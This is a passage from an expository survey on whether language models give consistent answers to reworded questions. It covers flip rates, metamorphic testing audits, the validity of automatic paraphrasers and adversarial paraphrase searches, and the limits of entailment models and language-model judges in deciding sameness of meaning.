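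Exact matching of text has a similar effect. Flouro and Chadwick report that an uncompressed model agreed with itself only 23.8% of the time, but they also observe that the format of its answers to arithmetic problems varied, so "12", "12 apples" and "The answer is 12" would count as different answers. Faghih and colleagues largely avoided these problems by using several judges for factual answers and treating equal numbers as the same answer.

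### Flips that are only chance

A fair baseline for a test with six wordings is to send one wording six times and score the answers with the same measure. Most of the studies above relied on deterministic decoding instead, which doesn't remove all variation on a commercial server.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) sent both models 15 questions about bird flu and five reframed versions of each question, repeating every prompt 30 times. The reframings went beyond paraphrase because they told the model how to reason, for instance step by step or by starting from a prior belief and updating it. They compared the replies using embeddings and reported average similarities between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

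GPT-5's score was significantly higher for reframed questions than for repeated ones, but the two scores aren't comparable. The score for repeats compares single replies, while the score for reframings first averages the embeddings of all 30 replies to each version, which removes most of the random variation. The higher score is therefore not evidence that rewording a question makes the answers more alike than repeating it does.

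High embedding similarity doesn't show that Dalla Pria and colleagues would have found few flips if they had counted them. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time under every wording. The averages would match almost perfectly, yet two single replies would disagree 48% of the time. Embeddings may also place "H5N1 can spread through breast milk" close to "H5N1 cannot spread through breast milk".

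Two of the studies described earlier, *AusClinBench* and Zhang, Cui and colleagues' tests of advice, counted how often answers changed when a question was simply repeated as well as when it was reworded. Both found that rewording caused more changes, usually by a wide margin. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain most changes after rewording, but it could explain much of the smallest figures, such as GPT-4.1's 3% on GSM8K.

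### Results for models from 2026

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four other models on 350 logic questions, each with four rewrites. The answer to every question was yes, no or "cannot be determined". One rewrite of each question reversed the right answer, so a model couldn't pass by giving the same answer every time.

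The models handled ordinary rephrasing well, getting both the original and a passive version right between 94.0% and 99.7% of the time. Rewrites that changed the logical form were harder. One replaces "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". GPT-5.4 got both versions right 93.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 72.4%. Another uses a double negative that many people would have to read twice: "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"

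GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of them. This gap is mostly due to the compounding described above. Multiplying the model's success rates on each rewrite, given a correct answer to the original, predicts about 59%. The model is weak on two kinds of rewrite rather than unstable in general.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presented four models with dilemmas, such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording 262 of these prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. As with accuracy, the average could stay steady even if individual answers changed in both directions.

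Searching for bad wordings can turn up more changed answers than sampling ordinary ones. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphraser trained to produce rewordings that keep the meaning but cause wrong answers. Stronger models were wrong on fewer of its individual rewordings, but even they failed on a noticeable share of questions when each question was judged by its worst rewording. Invariance as a 2-safety property covers such rewordings even if an ordinary user might never write them.

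None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, and published flip rates for those models are hard to find. The older figures probably overstate how often current models flip on school mathematics. They are a less reliable guide for obscure facts, where larger models weren't always more consistent.

### What reduces flips, and at what cost

In Faghih and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 family, larger models were much more stable on mathematics. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On SimpleQA, however, the rate rose from 9.1% to 15.0%. The smallest model declined to answer 90% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, so it had few answers to change.

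The effect of step-by-step reasoning differs between datasets in the same way. When the 8-billion-parameter version reasoned before answering, its mismatch rate fell from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500 and from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA, but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. The largest version also became less stable on SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues report that reasoning improves consistency on average, which is true for the four datasets combined but not for the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Reasoning can catch calculation errors, but it presumably can't supply facts that the model never learned.

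Gu and Chen also found that more reasoning had mixed effects. The share of questions that GPT-5.4-mini got right in all five versions rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's share stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved on several kinds of question, but its share fell from 92% to 20% on those about "all" and "some". It had begun answering "cannot be determined" to nearly half of these. Gu and Chen count every such answer as a mistake, though some might be defensible. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" doesn't imply that some unicorn is white, because it can be true when there are no unicorns.

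Just telling a model to think step by step made little difference in their tests. Lunardi and colleagues tried a version of this with older models, sampling five lines of reasoning per question and taking the majority answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency across wordings fell by about 7%.

A developer can also train a model to treat paraphrases alike. Pres and colleagues argue for making consistency an explicit training objective, so that answers don't change with wording or with irrelevant facts about the user. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried a simpler method on three small open models. In each training example, the model had to restate a question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that it would choose the same option for both.

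Choi measured stability by giving each model three wordings of a question, each with the options in eight different orders. He calculated accuracy for each wording and then the standard deviation of the three accuracies. For Llama 3.1 8B, training reduced the average standard deviation on general knowledge from about 0.22 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. On mathematics, the standard deviation also fell, from about 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B became more accurate but slightly less stable on mathematics. Only Qwen 3 4B improved on both measures in both subjects.

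Comparisons between models on this benchmark are less informative because Choi kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered inconsistently, so other models were bound to look more consistent. The measure also can't detect over-invariance, since all three wordings of a question have the same right answer. A model that learned to ignore small differences in wording could score well on it but fail on pairs like those in *PAWS*.

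Faghih and colleagues tested self-paraphrasing, which needs no training. The model writes several paraphrases of the question, then uses all of them to give one answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, though mostly by a small amount. GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while GPT-4o fell from 20.9% to 18.4%.

Self-paraphrasing had a larger effect on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it answered "I don't know" less often. It gained about nine wrong answers for every additional right one. Qwen 3 8B's wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. For someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, self-paraphrasing made these models worse. The experiment measured accuracy, not how often answers changed, so it doesn't show whether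 the new answers were more stable.

Another option is to send the model several wordings separately and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% accuracy with a single wording, while the most common answer was right for 93.6% of problems, using nine or ten requests per problem. Voting helps only when most wordings produce the right answer. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4o usually answered incorrectly or didn't answer, voting lowered accuracy from 17.4% to 16.3%.

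## What is tested when a program writes the paraphrases?

Most of the studies above used a program, called the paraphraser, to write the rewordings, because ten wordings for each of several thousand questions is more than a research team can comfortably write by hand. The paraphraser determines which pairs of texts the test compares, so its mistakes and the kinds of rewording it tends to produce affect the measured flip rate.

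### How programs reword a text

The simplest paraphrasers look up synonyms in a table. Many use WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and the program has to work out a word's sense before replacing it. If it picks the financial sense of "bank", it could turn "The bank was steep" into "The banking company was steep". *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service from IBM that offers 68 ways of altering a text, one of which replaces words with WordNet synonyms that fit the sense in context.

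Other programs apply grammatical rules, such as moving a clause or turning an active sentence into a passive one. The paraphrase keeps most of the original words but can still change the meaning. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" allows each person to speak a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" suggests that they all speak the same two.

In round-trip translation, a program translates a text into another language and then back. The second translation seldom restores the exact original words, so the result is usually a rewording. Tran notes that a more distant language causes more drift, so a tester can control how much the text changes by choosing the language. The meaning can also change, as it did when repeated round trips through Thai altered the story of the lorry driver.

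Many recent studies ask a language model for paraphrases and then filter the results. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had GPT-5.2 write four rewordings of each of 80 questions as part of a method for ranking models. They told it to preserve the intent, constraints, numbers and names, and not to answer the question. Some rewordings still showed "mild semantic drift", so they used a second prompt to have a model compare each one with the original, and kept only those it judged equivalent. They also rewrote the instructions for a judging model, and treated only five of the ten new versions as equivalent.

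### The relation that a paraphraser defines

If a paraphraser T writes the pairs, the input relation in the template becomes:

R(x, x′) holds if T can turn x into x′.

A program that paraphrases one question as another may not do the reverse. A language model may turn "yo what channel was homeland on" into "Which network broadcast Homeland?", but it is unlikely to produce the first question when asked to paraphrase the second. This asymmetry doesn't change the requirement for any single pair, because if f(x) equals f(x′), then f(x′) equals f(x). But it affects which pairs are in the test. Benchmark questions are mostly tidy, and a paraphraser tends to return tidy rewordings of them, so the test provides little evidence of how a model handles careless wording from real users.

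The word "can" in the definition is also a problem, because a language model that samples its words gives almost every text some tiny probability of appearing. Taken literally, the definition would connect nearly all texts, and only a constant model could satisfy exact invariance. In practice, testers draw a few rewordings of each question and report the share that change the answer. This share is an average weighted by how often the paraphraser produces each kind of rewording, so another paraphraser could give a different average for the same model.

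Tran makes a related complaint about simpler alterations. Research groups usually write their own code, so "typos" in two studies may refer to different edits. The *perturber* service gives each alteration a fixed definition, and its rule-based alterations always return the same output for the same text and settings. Researchers can therefore be sure that two studies using it tested the same relation. But that relation isn't necessarily sameness of meaning, since one alteration replaces "their" with the wrong word, "there".

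### An audit of 561,000 tests

Cho and colleagues did the largest audit of tests like these. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. Most require the output to stay the same after some change to the input, but others require it to change, for example when someone adds a "not".

The researchers implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging entailment, rating the sentiment of a text, and naming the relation between two people or things. They used ordinary code for simple changes and a language model, Hermes 2, for most of the harder ones. They then ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 itself. Using Hermes 2 in both roles could have favoured it, since a model's own phrasing may be easy for it to process. Any such advantage was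 too small to keep Hermes 2 from having the highest violation rate of the three (21%, compared with 14% for GPT-4).

On average, 18% of tests violated their relation, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The table gives the rates for several ways of rewording a text and for leaving it unchanged.

| Change to the text | Tests that violated the relation |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 19% |
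| Paraphrase with a language model | 17% |
| Translate into another language and back | 16% |
| Switch between active and passive | 15% |
| No change | 10% |

The last row gives a baseline for interpreting the others. When a model received exactly the same text twice, its two answers still counted as different 10% of the time, either because they varied by chance or because the comparison was too strict. So a large part of the 17% for paraphrases may have causes other than paraphrasing. The true baseline for paraphrases is probably below 10%, though, because a larger share of the unchanged texts came from the two tasks with the most violations.

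The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check which errors the relations missed. In about 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake twice. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the cases that started with a wrong answer. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Checking only the original answer in those cases would have missed any fault in the second answer.

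### What the violations turned out to be

The researchers then read 967 violations by hand, choosing three from nearly every combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults. Because rare and common kinds of violation counted equally in this sample, that figure can't be applied directly to all the roughly 99,000 violations. If it could, the overall violation rate of 18% would mean a real fault rate of about 11%.

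The change to the input caused the most common false alarms. Sometimes it altered the text too much, as when a program that adds misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Failing to recover "capital" from that doesn't show much of a weakness in a model. Other times the change was too small. A relation may require the answer to differ after a program replaces a text's keywords, but if the program picks unimportant words, the same answer is still correct.

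Comparing the outputs caused further false alarms. Cho and colleagues counted two free-text answers as the same if the similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.8. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage doesn't give the answer, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In the relation-naming task, 24% of the false alarms arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both Charles I's son and his successor.

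A few violations fit none of these descriptions, such as those where the model returned nothing. There was only one case where the relation itself made no sense for the text.

Comparing outputs can also miss real faults. The researchers chose similarity cutoffs that kept 75% of the real violations in a preliminary sample, so they presumably missed about a quarter of them. The 18% therefore leaves out some real violations, in addition to including many false alarms.

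Repeating each test and keeping only the violations that recur in all ten runs would remove some false alarms but leave the share of real faults at about 60%, by the figures from Cho and colleagues. They reran every violation nine more times, and 28% recurred in all ten runs. Among the violations they had read by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, probably because a rewording that asks a different question will keep getting a different answer. False alarms from comparing outputs rarely recurred, and the two effects roughly cancel.

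A year later, one of the researchers, Terragni (2026), wrote in *From Untestable to Testable* that false alarms are hard to avoid when testing language software because language is ambiguous. Earlier studies of such software had reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so he doesn't think language models have made the problem worse. He recommends that companies run a handful of relations whenever they change a model or its instructions, and check whether the violation rate changes. This is a more modest use of the tests and probably a sounder one. If the pairs stay fixed, the same bad rewordings are present every time, so a sudden rise in the rate is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

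Terragni also points out that one relation can generate millions of tests without anyone labelling the answers. More tests reduce random error, but they don't reduce the share of bad rewordings. He asks researchers for transformations that preserve meaning more reliably.

### How often rewordings keep their meaning

Tran tested whether the alterations made by *perturber* preserve meaning. The service produced 313 pairs from six short texts, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the two texts in each pair meant the same thing. The judge accepted all layout changes, such as doubled spaces, giving them a score of 1.00. Word-level changes scored 0.74.

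Only one of the 15 word-level alterations uses synonyms, and most of the others introduce typing errors, change the spacing or drop small words. The 0.74 figure therefore does not measure the share of synonym substitutions or paraphrases that are valid. Six texts is also a very small sample, as Tran acknowledges.

The judge also made mistakes. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran's table cuts the rewrite off there, but a question with that opening seems very unlikely to ask for the name of a city. Alterations meant to change the content still scored 0.15.

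The medical study by Alkaeed and colleagues gives a better idea of how often a language model's paraphrases fail. Entailment classifiers and a clinician rejected 239 of the 2,000 paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini wrote, or about 12%. The questions were specialised and the model was an older one. A stronger paraphraser with a filter should do considerably better, but even a few per cent of bad paraphrases can distort the results.

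### A floor under the measured rate

Suppose that 3% of the paraphrases in a test are invalid because they change the original's meaning, and that the model's answer changes on 80% of these. Invalid paraphrases then cause violations in 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4% of all pairs. If the measured violation rate is 5%, they account for 2.4/5, or 48%, of the violations. The other 2.6 percentage points come from valid pairs, which make up 97% of the test, so the violation rate on valid pairs is 2.6/97, or about 2.7%.

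In general:

m = e × c + (1 − e) × v

Here m is the measured violation rate, e is the share of paraphrases that are invalid, c is the share of invalid paraphrases that change the answer, and v is the violation rate on valid pairs. In the table, e is fixed at 3% and c at 80%, while v varies.

| True rate on valid pairs (v) | Measured rate (m) | Share of violations caused by invalid paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
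| 10% | 12.1% | 20% |
| 2.7% | 5.0% | 48% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 0% | 2.4% | 100% |

As models improve, the measured rate levels off at 2.4%. The last two rows describe a model that fails on one valid pair in a thousand and a model that never fails, yet their measured rates are almost the same.

Even a model that always answers correctly can't get below this floor, because when an invalid paraphrase changes the right answer, the model has to change its answer too. Suppose 80% of the invalid paraphrases change the right answer. A model could then score below 2.4% only by giving the same answer to some questions whose right answers differ, which is over-invariance. Training a model to push the measured rate down to 1% would therefore make it worse.

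Invalid paraphrases make up a larger share of a model's violations when the model makes few mistakes of its own. This would explain why GPT-5's extra check of the paraphrases in Faghih and colleagues' tests changed GPT-4.1's results more than those of the weakest models.

A tester can correct for invalid paraphrases only if their share is known fairly accurately. Suppose the tester reads 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds 9 invalid. The best estimate of the invalid share is 3%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. If the measured rate is 5% and c is still 80%, the true rate on valid pairs could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.8%.

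Reading the violations is a better use of the tester's time. If 52% of 200 randomly chosen violations are real, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so real violations make up between about 2.3% and 3.0% of all pairs. This also avoids having to guess c, but it requires people to agree on which paraphrases are valid, and they often disagree about borderline cases.

### Searching for the worst paraphrase

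Exact invariance covers even rare paraphrases, so a natural way to test it is an adversarial search, which tries many rewordings of a question and keeps one that changes the answer. Searching this way makes the problem of invalid paraphrases much worse.

Under the earlier assumptions that 3% of paraphrases are invalid and 80% of these change the answer, a single random paraphrase produces a false violation 2.4% of the time, even if the model never changes its answer on a valid paraphrase. A search that tries 50 independent paraphrases of each question finds at least one false violation for 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%, of the questions. A filter that catches nine in ten of the invalid paraphrases reduces this to 11%, but trying 500 paraphrases instead of 50 raises it back to 70%.

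Actual searches are worse than random ones in this respect because they use earlier results to choose what to try next. Changing a question's meaning is one of the most reliable ways to change the answer, so a search whose paraphrases must pass a filter will tend to find changes of meaning that the filter misses.

*SPARTA* looks for descriptions that make a program outline the wrong object in a picture. It reports that language-model judges accepted paraphrases that read like riddles. One replaced "the youngest person" with a long description of whoever would be nearest the start if everybody lined up in order of birth. The paper criticizes this paraphrase as wordy and indirect. It also seems to be wrong, since the first person in order of birth is the oldest. Another paraphrase described a sauce without naming it, so that it could equally have been oil or dressing.

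The published precision and recall figures imply that people accepted 111 of the 310 pairs in the hand-labelled sample. With a simple prompt, the judge Qwen3-32B accepted 223 pairs, and people agreed with 107 of these, or 48%. The researchers then gave the judge more detailed instructions, required capital letters and final punctuation to match, and rejected any pair with an embedding similarity below 0.825. This stricter filter accepted 140 pairs, and people agreed with 94, or 67%.

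That is a clear improvement, but a third of the accepted paraphrases were still invalid. The filter may also do worse on new pairs, because the researchers chose this combination for its performance on the same 310 pairs. They concede that none of the search methods guarantees a valid paraphrase. When they took the most damaging accepted paraphrase from several methods, it reduced the outline's accuracy by at least a tenth for up to 68% of the test items. If a third of those paraphrases were invalid, a valid paraphrase would have caused that drop for only about 46% of items, although a further search might find valid replacements for some of the invalid ones.

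In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave models a passage and a question, then searched for rewordings of the question that led to answers the passage didn't support. For methods that try thousands of candidates, they used embedding similarity as a low-compute filter during the search. A language-model judge then checked whether the selected rewording and the original question entailed each other, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the rewording passed this check.

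In tests on two small models with similarity cutoffs from 0.75 to 0.95, the judge rejected between 85% and 100% of the apparent successes. Even at 0.99, it rejected 60% for one model and 67% for the other. These rates are consistently high but rough, since each seems, from the fractions, to be based on only 12 to 15 questions. A cutoff of 0.95, which the earlier study of clinical questions used, may be reasonable for ordinary rewordings, but it gives little protection against a search.

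The stricter judge also made mistakes. Two people independently checked a sample of 150 examples. Of the pairs that the judge had called equivalent, one person rejected 18% and the other rejected 11%. If those rates held across all the data, invalid pairs could explain at most about 18 percentage points of any reported success rate. GPT-5-mini's highest rate was 70%, on passages that contradict common knowledge, and most of that would remain. Its rates on the other two datasets were between 15% and 25%, and invalid pairs could account for much of those.

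Some of the paper's examples of successful attacks are doubtful. According to one passage, investigators of an earthquake first suspected one fault, and two institutes later proposed other explanations. The original question asked for the "initial suspected cause", while the rewording asked for the "leading theory". The model replied that it couldn't answer from the passage, which is defensible because the passage doesn't identify a leading theory. Another rewording changed "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share", so the question no longer made sense.

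Other examples look like real faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read a passage about farmers who had driven hawks away from their chickens, and correctly answered that disease among the chickens would probably fall. After a straightforward rewording of the question, it said it couldn't answer from the passage.

A search returns only one winning paraphrase per question, so people can read them all. To refute exact invariance, a tester needs only one pair that readers accept as valid. Estimating how often ordinary users will meet such a fault requires a different test, with rewordings that were not selected for making the model fail.

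## Can an entailment model or a language-model judge decide sameness of meaning?

Most of the filters described so far rely on an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another), a language-model judge, or both. Testers use these tools on both halves of the template, to decide whether one question rewords another and whether two answers are the same.

### Entailment in both directions

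Bidirectional entailment counts two texts as equivalent only if the model finds that each entails the other. It should accept "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" as equivalent. It should reject either sentence paired with "Paris, on the Seine, is the capital of France." That sentence entails the other two, but they don't entail it because they don't mention the river.

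A short answer such as "Paris" isn't a statement on its own, so nothing follows from it without context. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore put the question in front of each answer before giving the two answers to the classifier. After "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" carries the same information as "The capital of France is Paris."

The test fits questions less well, because a question is neither true nor false and so can't follow from another in the ordinary sense. A classifier will still label a pair of questions, though. A reasonable substitute is to say that one question covers another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. "Where and when was Feynman born?" covers "Where was Feynman born?", but not the other way round. A classifier trained on statements may not follow this relation when it labels questions.

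### Sorting answers into clusters

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about an answer. Suppose it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, comes to 0.94 if these count as three outcomes. If the first two count as one, it drops to 0.33. The lower figure is the semantic entropy, and to compute it one has to sort the answers by meaning. The procedure works like this:

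1. Sample several answers to the question (usually ten), and put the first in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, running the entailment model in both directions.
3. If it matches, add it to that cluster. If it matches none of them, start a new cluster.
4. When every answer has a cluster, add up the probabilities within each one and compute the entropy of the totals.

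Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each answer with only one member of each cluster, which they justify by the transitivity of semantic equivalence. In an appendix, they concede that their classifier sometimes labels pairs as equivalent when they aren't quite. Its labels are therefore not strictly transitive, and the clusters might depend on the order of the comparisons. They add that this causes no noticeable problem in practice.

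The order can matter. Suppose three answers to "Where was Richard Feynman born?" are "Queens" (A), "New York City" (B) and "Manhattan" (C). A lenient classifier might match A with B and B with C, since both boroughs are in the city, but not A with C.

| Order of processing | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C or A, C, B | {A, B} and {C} |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | {A, B, C} |
| C, B, A or C, A, B | {B, C} and {A} |

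Suppose a model gives ten equally weighted answers: five are "Queens", four are "Manhattan" and one is "New York City". If a "Queens" answer comes first, the clusters have six and four members and the entropy is 0.67. If a "Manhattan" answer comes first, the clusters have five members each and the entropy is 0.69. But if "New York City" comes first, which happens one time in ten when the order is random, all ten answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0, as if there were no uncertainty.

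Other clustering rules don't solve this problem. One rule merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but in this example it always groups Queens with Manhattan. Another rule adds an answer to a cluster only if it matches every existing member. This keeps Queens and Manhattan separate, but the order still determines which of them "New York City" is grouped with.

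A test for changed answers doesn't need clusters if it has a fixed reference. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding when software may act on a model's answer without human review. It keeps one answer as the anchor and compares every other answer only with the anchor, so it doesn't rely on transitivity. The result depends on which answer is the anchor. If the anchor is "New York City", none of the ten answers above counts as a change, but if it is "Queens", the four Manhattan answers do. A tester who wants to find the most common answer still has to cluster the answers.

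### Whether the errors are harmless

Kuhn and colleagues supported their reply by inspecting outputs and labelling 300 cases by hand from each of two datasets. The classifier was right on 92.7% of the cases from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from a dataset of questions about passages. They didn't count how often the clusters changed with the order of the answers. Sorting ten answers takes at least nine comparisons, and if each independently had a 92.7% chance of being right, all nine would be right only about half the time. Errors are probably concentrated in awkward questions, so the true share of questions sorted without error should be higher.

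The method worked for their purpose. They measured how often a wrongly answered question had higher uncertainty than a correctly answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.83, compared with 0.80 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Most of the answers were a few words long. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61 of 100 cases.

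Entailment models can have trouble with longer answers even when they make sense. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, sampled 20 answers to each question, kept those that a language model had labelled correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair was "Charles Darwin." and a sentence stating that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the entailment model gave an average probability of 0.291 that one answer followed from the other.

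Some of these rejections are correct. The date doesn't follow from the bare name, so a perfect classifier would find entailment in only one direction and score the Darwin pair at 0.5. The low scores in a second test are harder to justify. It paired a full sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris.", with the dataset's bare answer, "Paris", and the average score was 0.265. Some of the sentences may have contained extra details, but adding the question was supposed to handle pairs like these.

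These errors can ruin the final measure. When Hoche and colleagues let models answer at any length, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.58 on TriviaQA across three models, barely better than guessing. These models differ from those in the original study. When they replaced only the entailment model with an encoder they had trained to recognise answers that agree, the score rose to 0.84. The reply that errors are harmless therefore holds up fairly well for short answers but badly for answers of varying length.

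Entailment models also merge answers that differ. Chejarla checked a random 200 of the 9,812 pairs that one model had merged and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16, or 8%, clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of distinct names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits. The model was smaller than the one in the original study, one person did all the labelling, and the check couldn't reveal any true matches that the model had missed. Still, on these tasks, every method based on agreement was slightly worse at detecting wrong answers, by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, when it used the entailment model instead of a simple rule that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and then looks for identical text.

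McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared whole clusterings of answers with a person's. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The questions, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven," had several right answers. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotator about whether two answers belonged together.

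| Method | Annotator found several meanings | Annotator found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 85% | 89% |
| Language-model judge | 84% | 80% |
| Best embedding method | 82% | 80% |

Every disagreement in the last column is a false split, so the language-model judge separated a fifth of the pairs that the annotator considered the same. False splits make the entropy too high. McCabe and colleagues also found that small samples usually make it too low, because ten answers tend to miss the rarer meanings. The two errors can partly cancel, so the entropy estimate can look plausible even when the clusters are wrong.

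### Which relation the classifier should compute

Better classifiers would remove many of these errors but would not fix the problem with the Darwin pair. Two-way entailment is transitive when computed perfectly, but it still puts the short answer and the long one in different classes. Someone who only asked who wrote the book would want them in the same class.

One way to loosen the test is to accept compatible answers. Chejarla defines such a rule for dates, in which a missing month or day matches anything. "2000" then matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but those two don't match each other. Kuhn and colleagues attribute non-transitivity to classification errors. That is right for strict entailment, but compatibility isn't transitive even when a program computes it perfectly.

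Hoche and colleagues aim for a different relation, in which two responses match if they give the same answer to the question. This is an equivalence relation as long as each response gives exactly one answer at a fixed level of detail. Responses to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" usually meet that condition, but responses to "Where was Feynman born?" don't unless the tester specifies a borough or a city. The relation is also harder to learn. The researchers needed to know the right answers to train their encoder, because they used pairs of correct answers as examples of agreement and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as examples of disagreement. And since the trained encoder applies a cutoff to a similarity score, it may still match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

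### Errors that depend on the pair

A judge is more likely to confuse a kiwano with a kiwi than with a tractor. This pattern makes its errors harder to correct, even if we know exactly how often it makes each one.

Suppose a judge wrongly matches Queens with Brooklyn 75% of the time and makes no other mistakes. If a model answers Boston half the time and Queens half the time, the judge matches two random answers with probability 0.5. If the model answers Boston 60% of the time and Queens and Brooklyn 20% each, the probability of a match is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.75, which is also 0.5. But the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The share of matching pairs is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at patterns of verdicts among three or more answers.

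Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, proved a worst-case result for three possible meanings and verdicts only slightly better than noise. For some judges, two sets of probabilities with different entropies give the same averages for every tree-shaped pattern linking up to four answers, so patterns linking five are needed to distinguish them.

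The difficult judges have to be more informative than judges that treat all meanings alike. Let Δ be how much the two answers' meanings affect the probability of a match. If a judge treats all meanings alike, the entropy can still be estimated accurately as the number of answers n grows if Δ shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/4). For the difficult judges, Δ has to shrink more slowly than n^(−5/8). At 10,000 answers, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 0.001 and 0.003.

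Actual judges are far better than that, and testers collect ten answers rather than 10,000, so the theorem doesn't show how wrong any published entropy is. It also assumes that the judge's errors on different pairs are independent once the meanings are fixed. But it does show that two judges can make the same number of mistakes while one of them makes the entropy much harder to recover, so a judge's overall error rate isn't all that matters.

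### When readers disagree about entailment

All these error rates treat some person's label as correct. ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each pair of sentences, shows how much the label can depend on the person. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) gives an example from it. The first sentence is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful," and the second is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Of 100 annotators, 25 thought the second followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 chose neither.

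A classifier that answers "neither" agrees with fewer than half of these readers, and any other answer would agree with even fewer. The 25 who saw entailment may have taken "can be" to imply "but aren't always", a common reading. We would need a rule about which implications count before we could call their answer an error.

The dataset shows that some disputes remain after 100 more people answer. It doesn't measure how common such disputes are, because its creators chose pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

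Choi tested on 3,113 pairs whether logical words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" could identify the pairs people disagree about. People disagreed slightly more when the second sentence contained such words, though mistakes by the program that identified the words could affect that result. Features of this kind explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement between pairs and couldn't pick out the most disputed ones, so a tester has to ask several people about each pair to find them.

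Bidirectional entailment requires two entailment judgements, one in each direction. If 80% of readers accept the entailment in each direction, the share who accept both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Readers have much less to dispute when the answers are just names or numbers. For example, "Charles Darwin" and "Alfred Wallace" are clearly different answers to a question about who wrote a book.

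### The circularity objection

If a tester uses another model to check whether two wordings mean the same thing, that model's verdicts may also depend on wording. Cho and colleagues caught an error in which GPT-4 changed its verdict about entailment after a paraphrase. If the judge has the flaw the test is meant to detect, it seems that someone has to test the judge first, which requires another judge.

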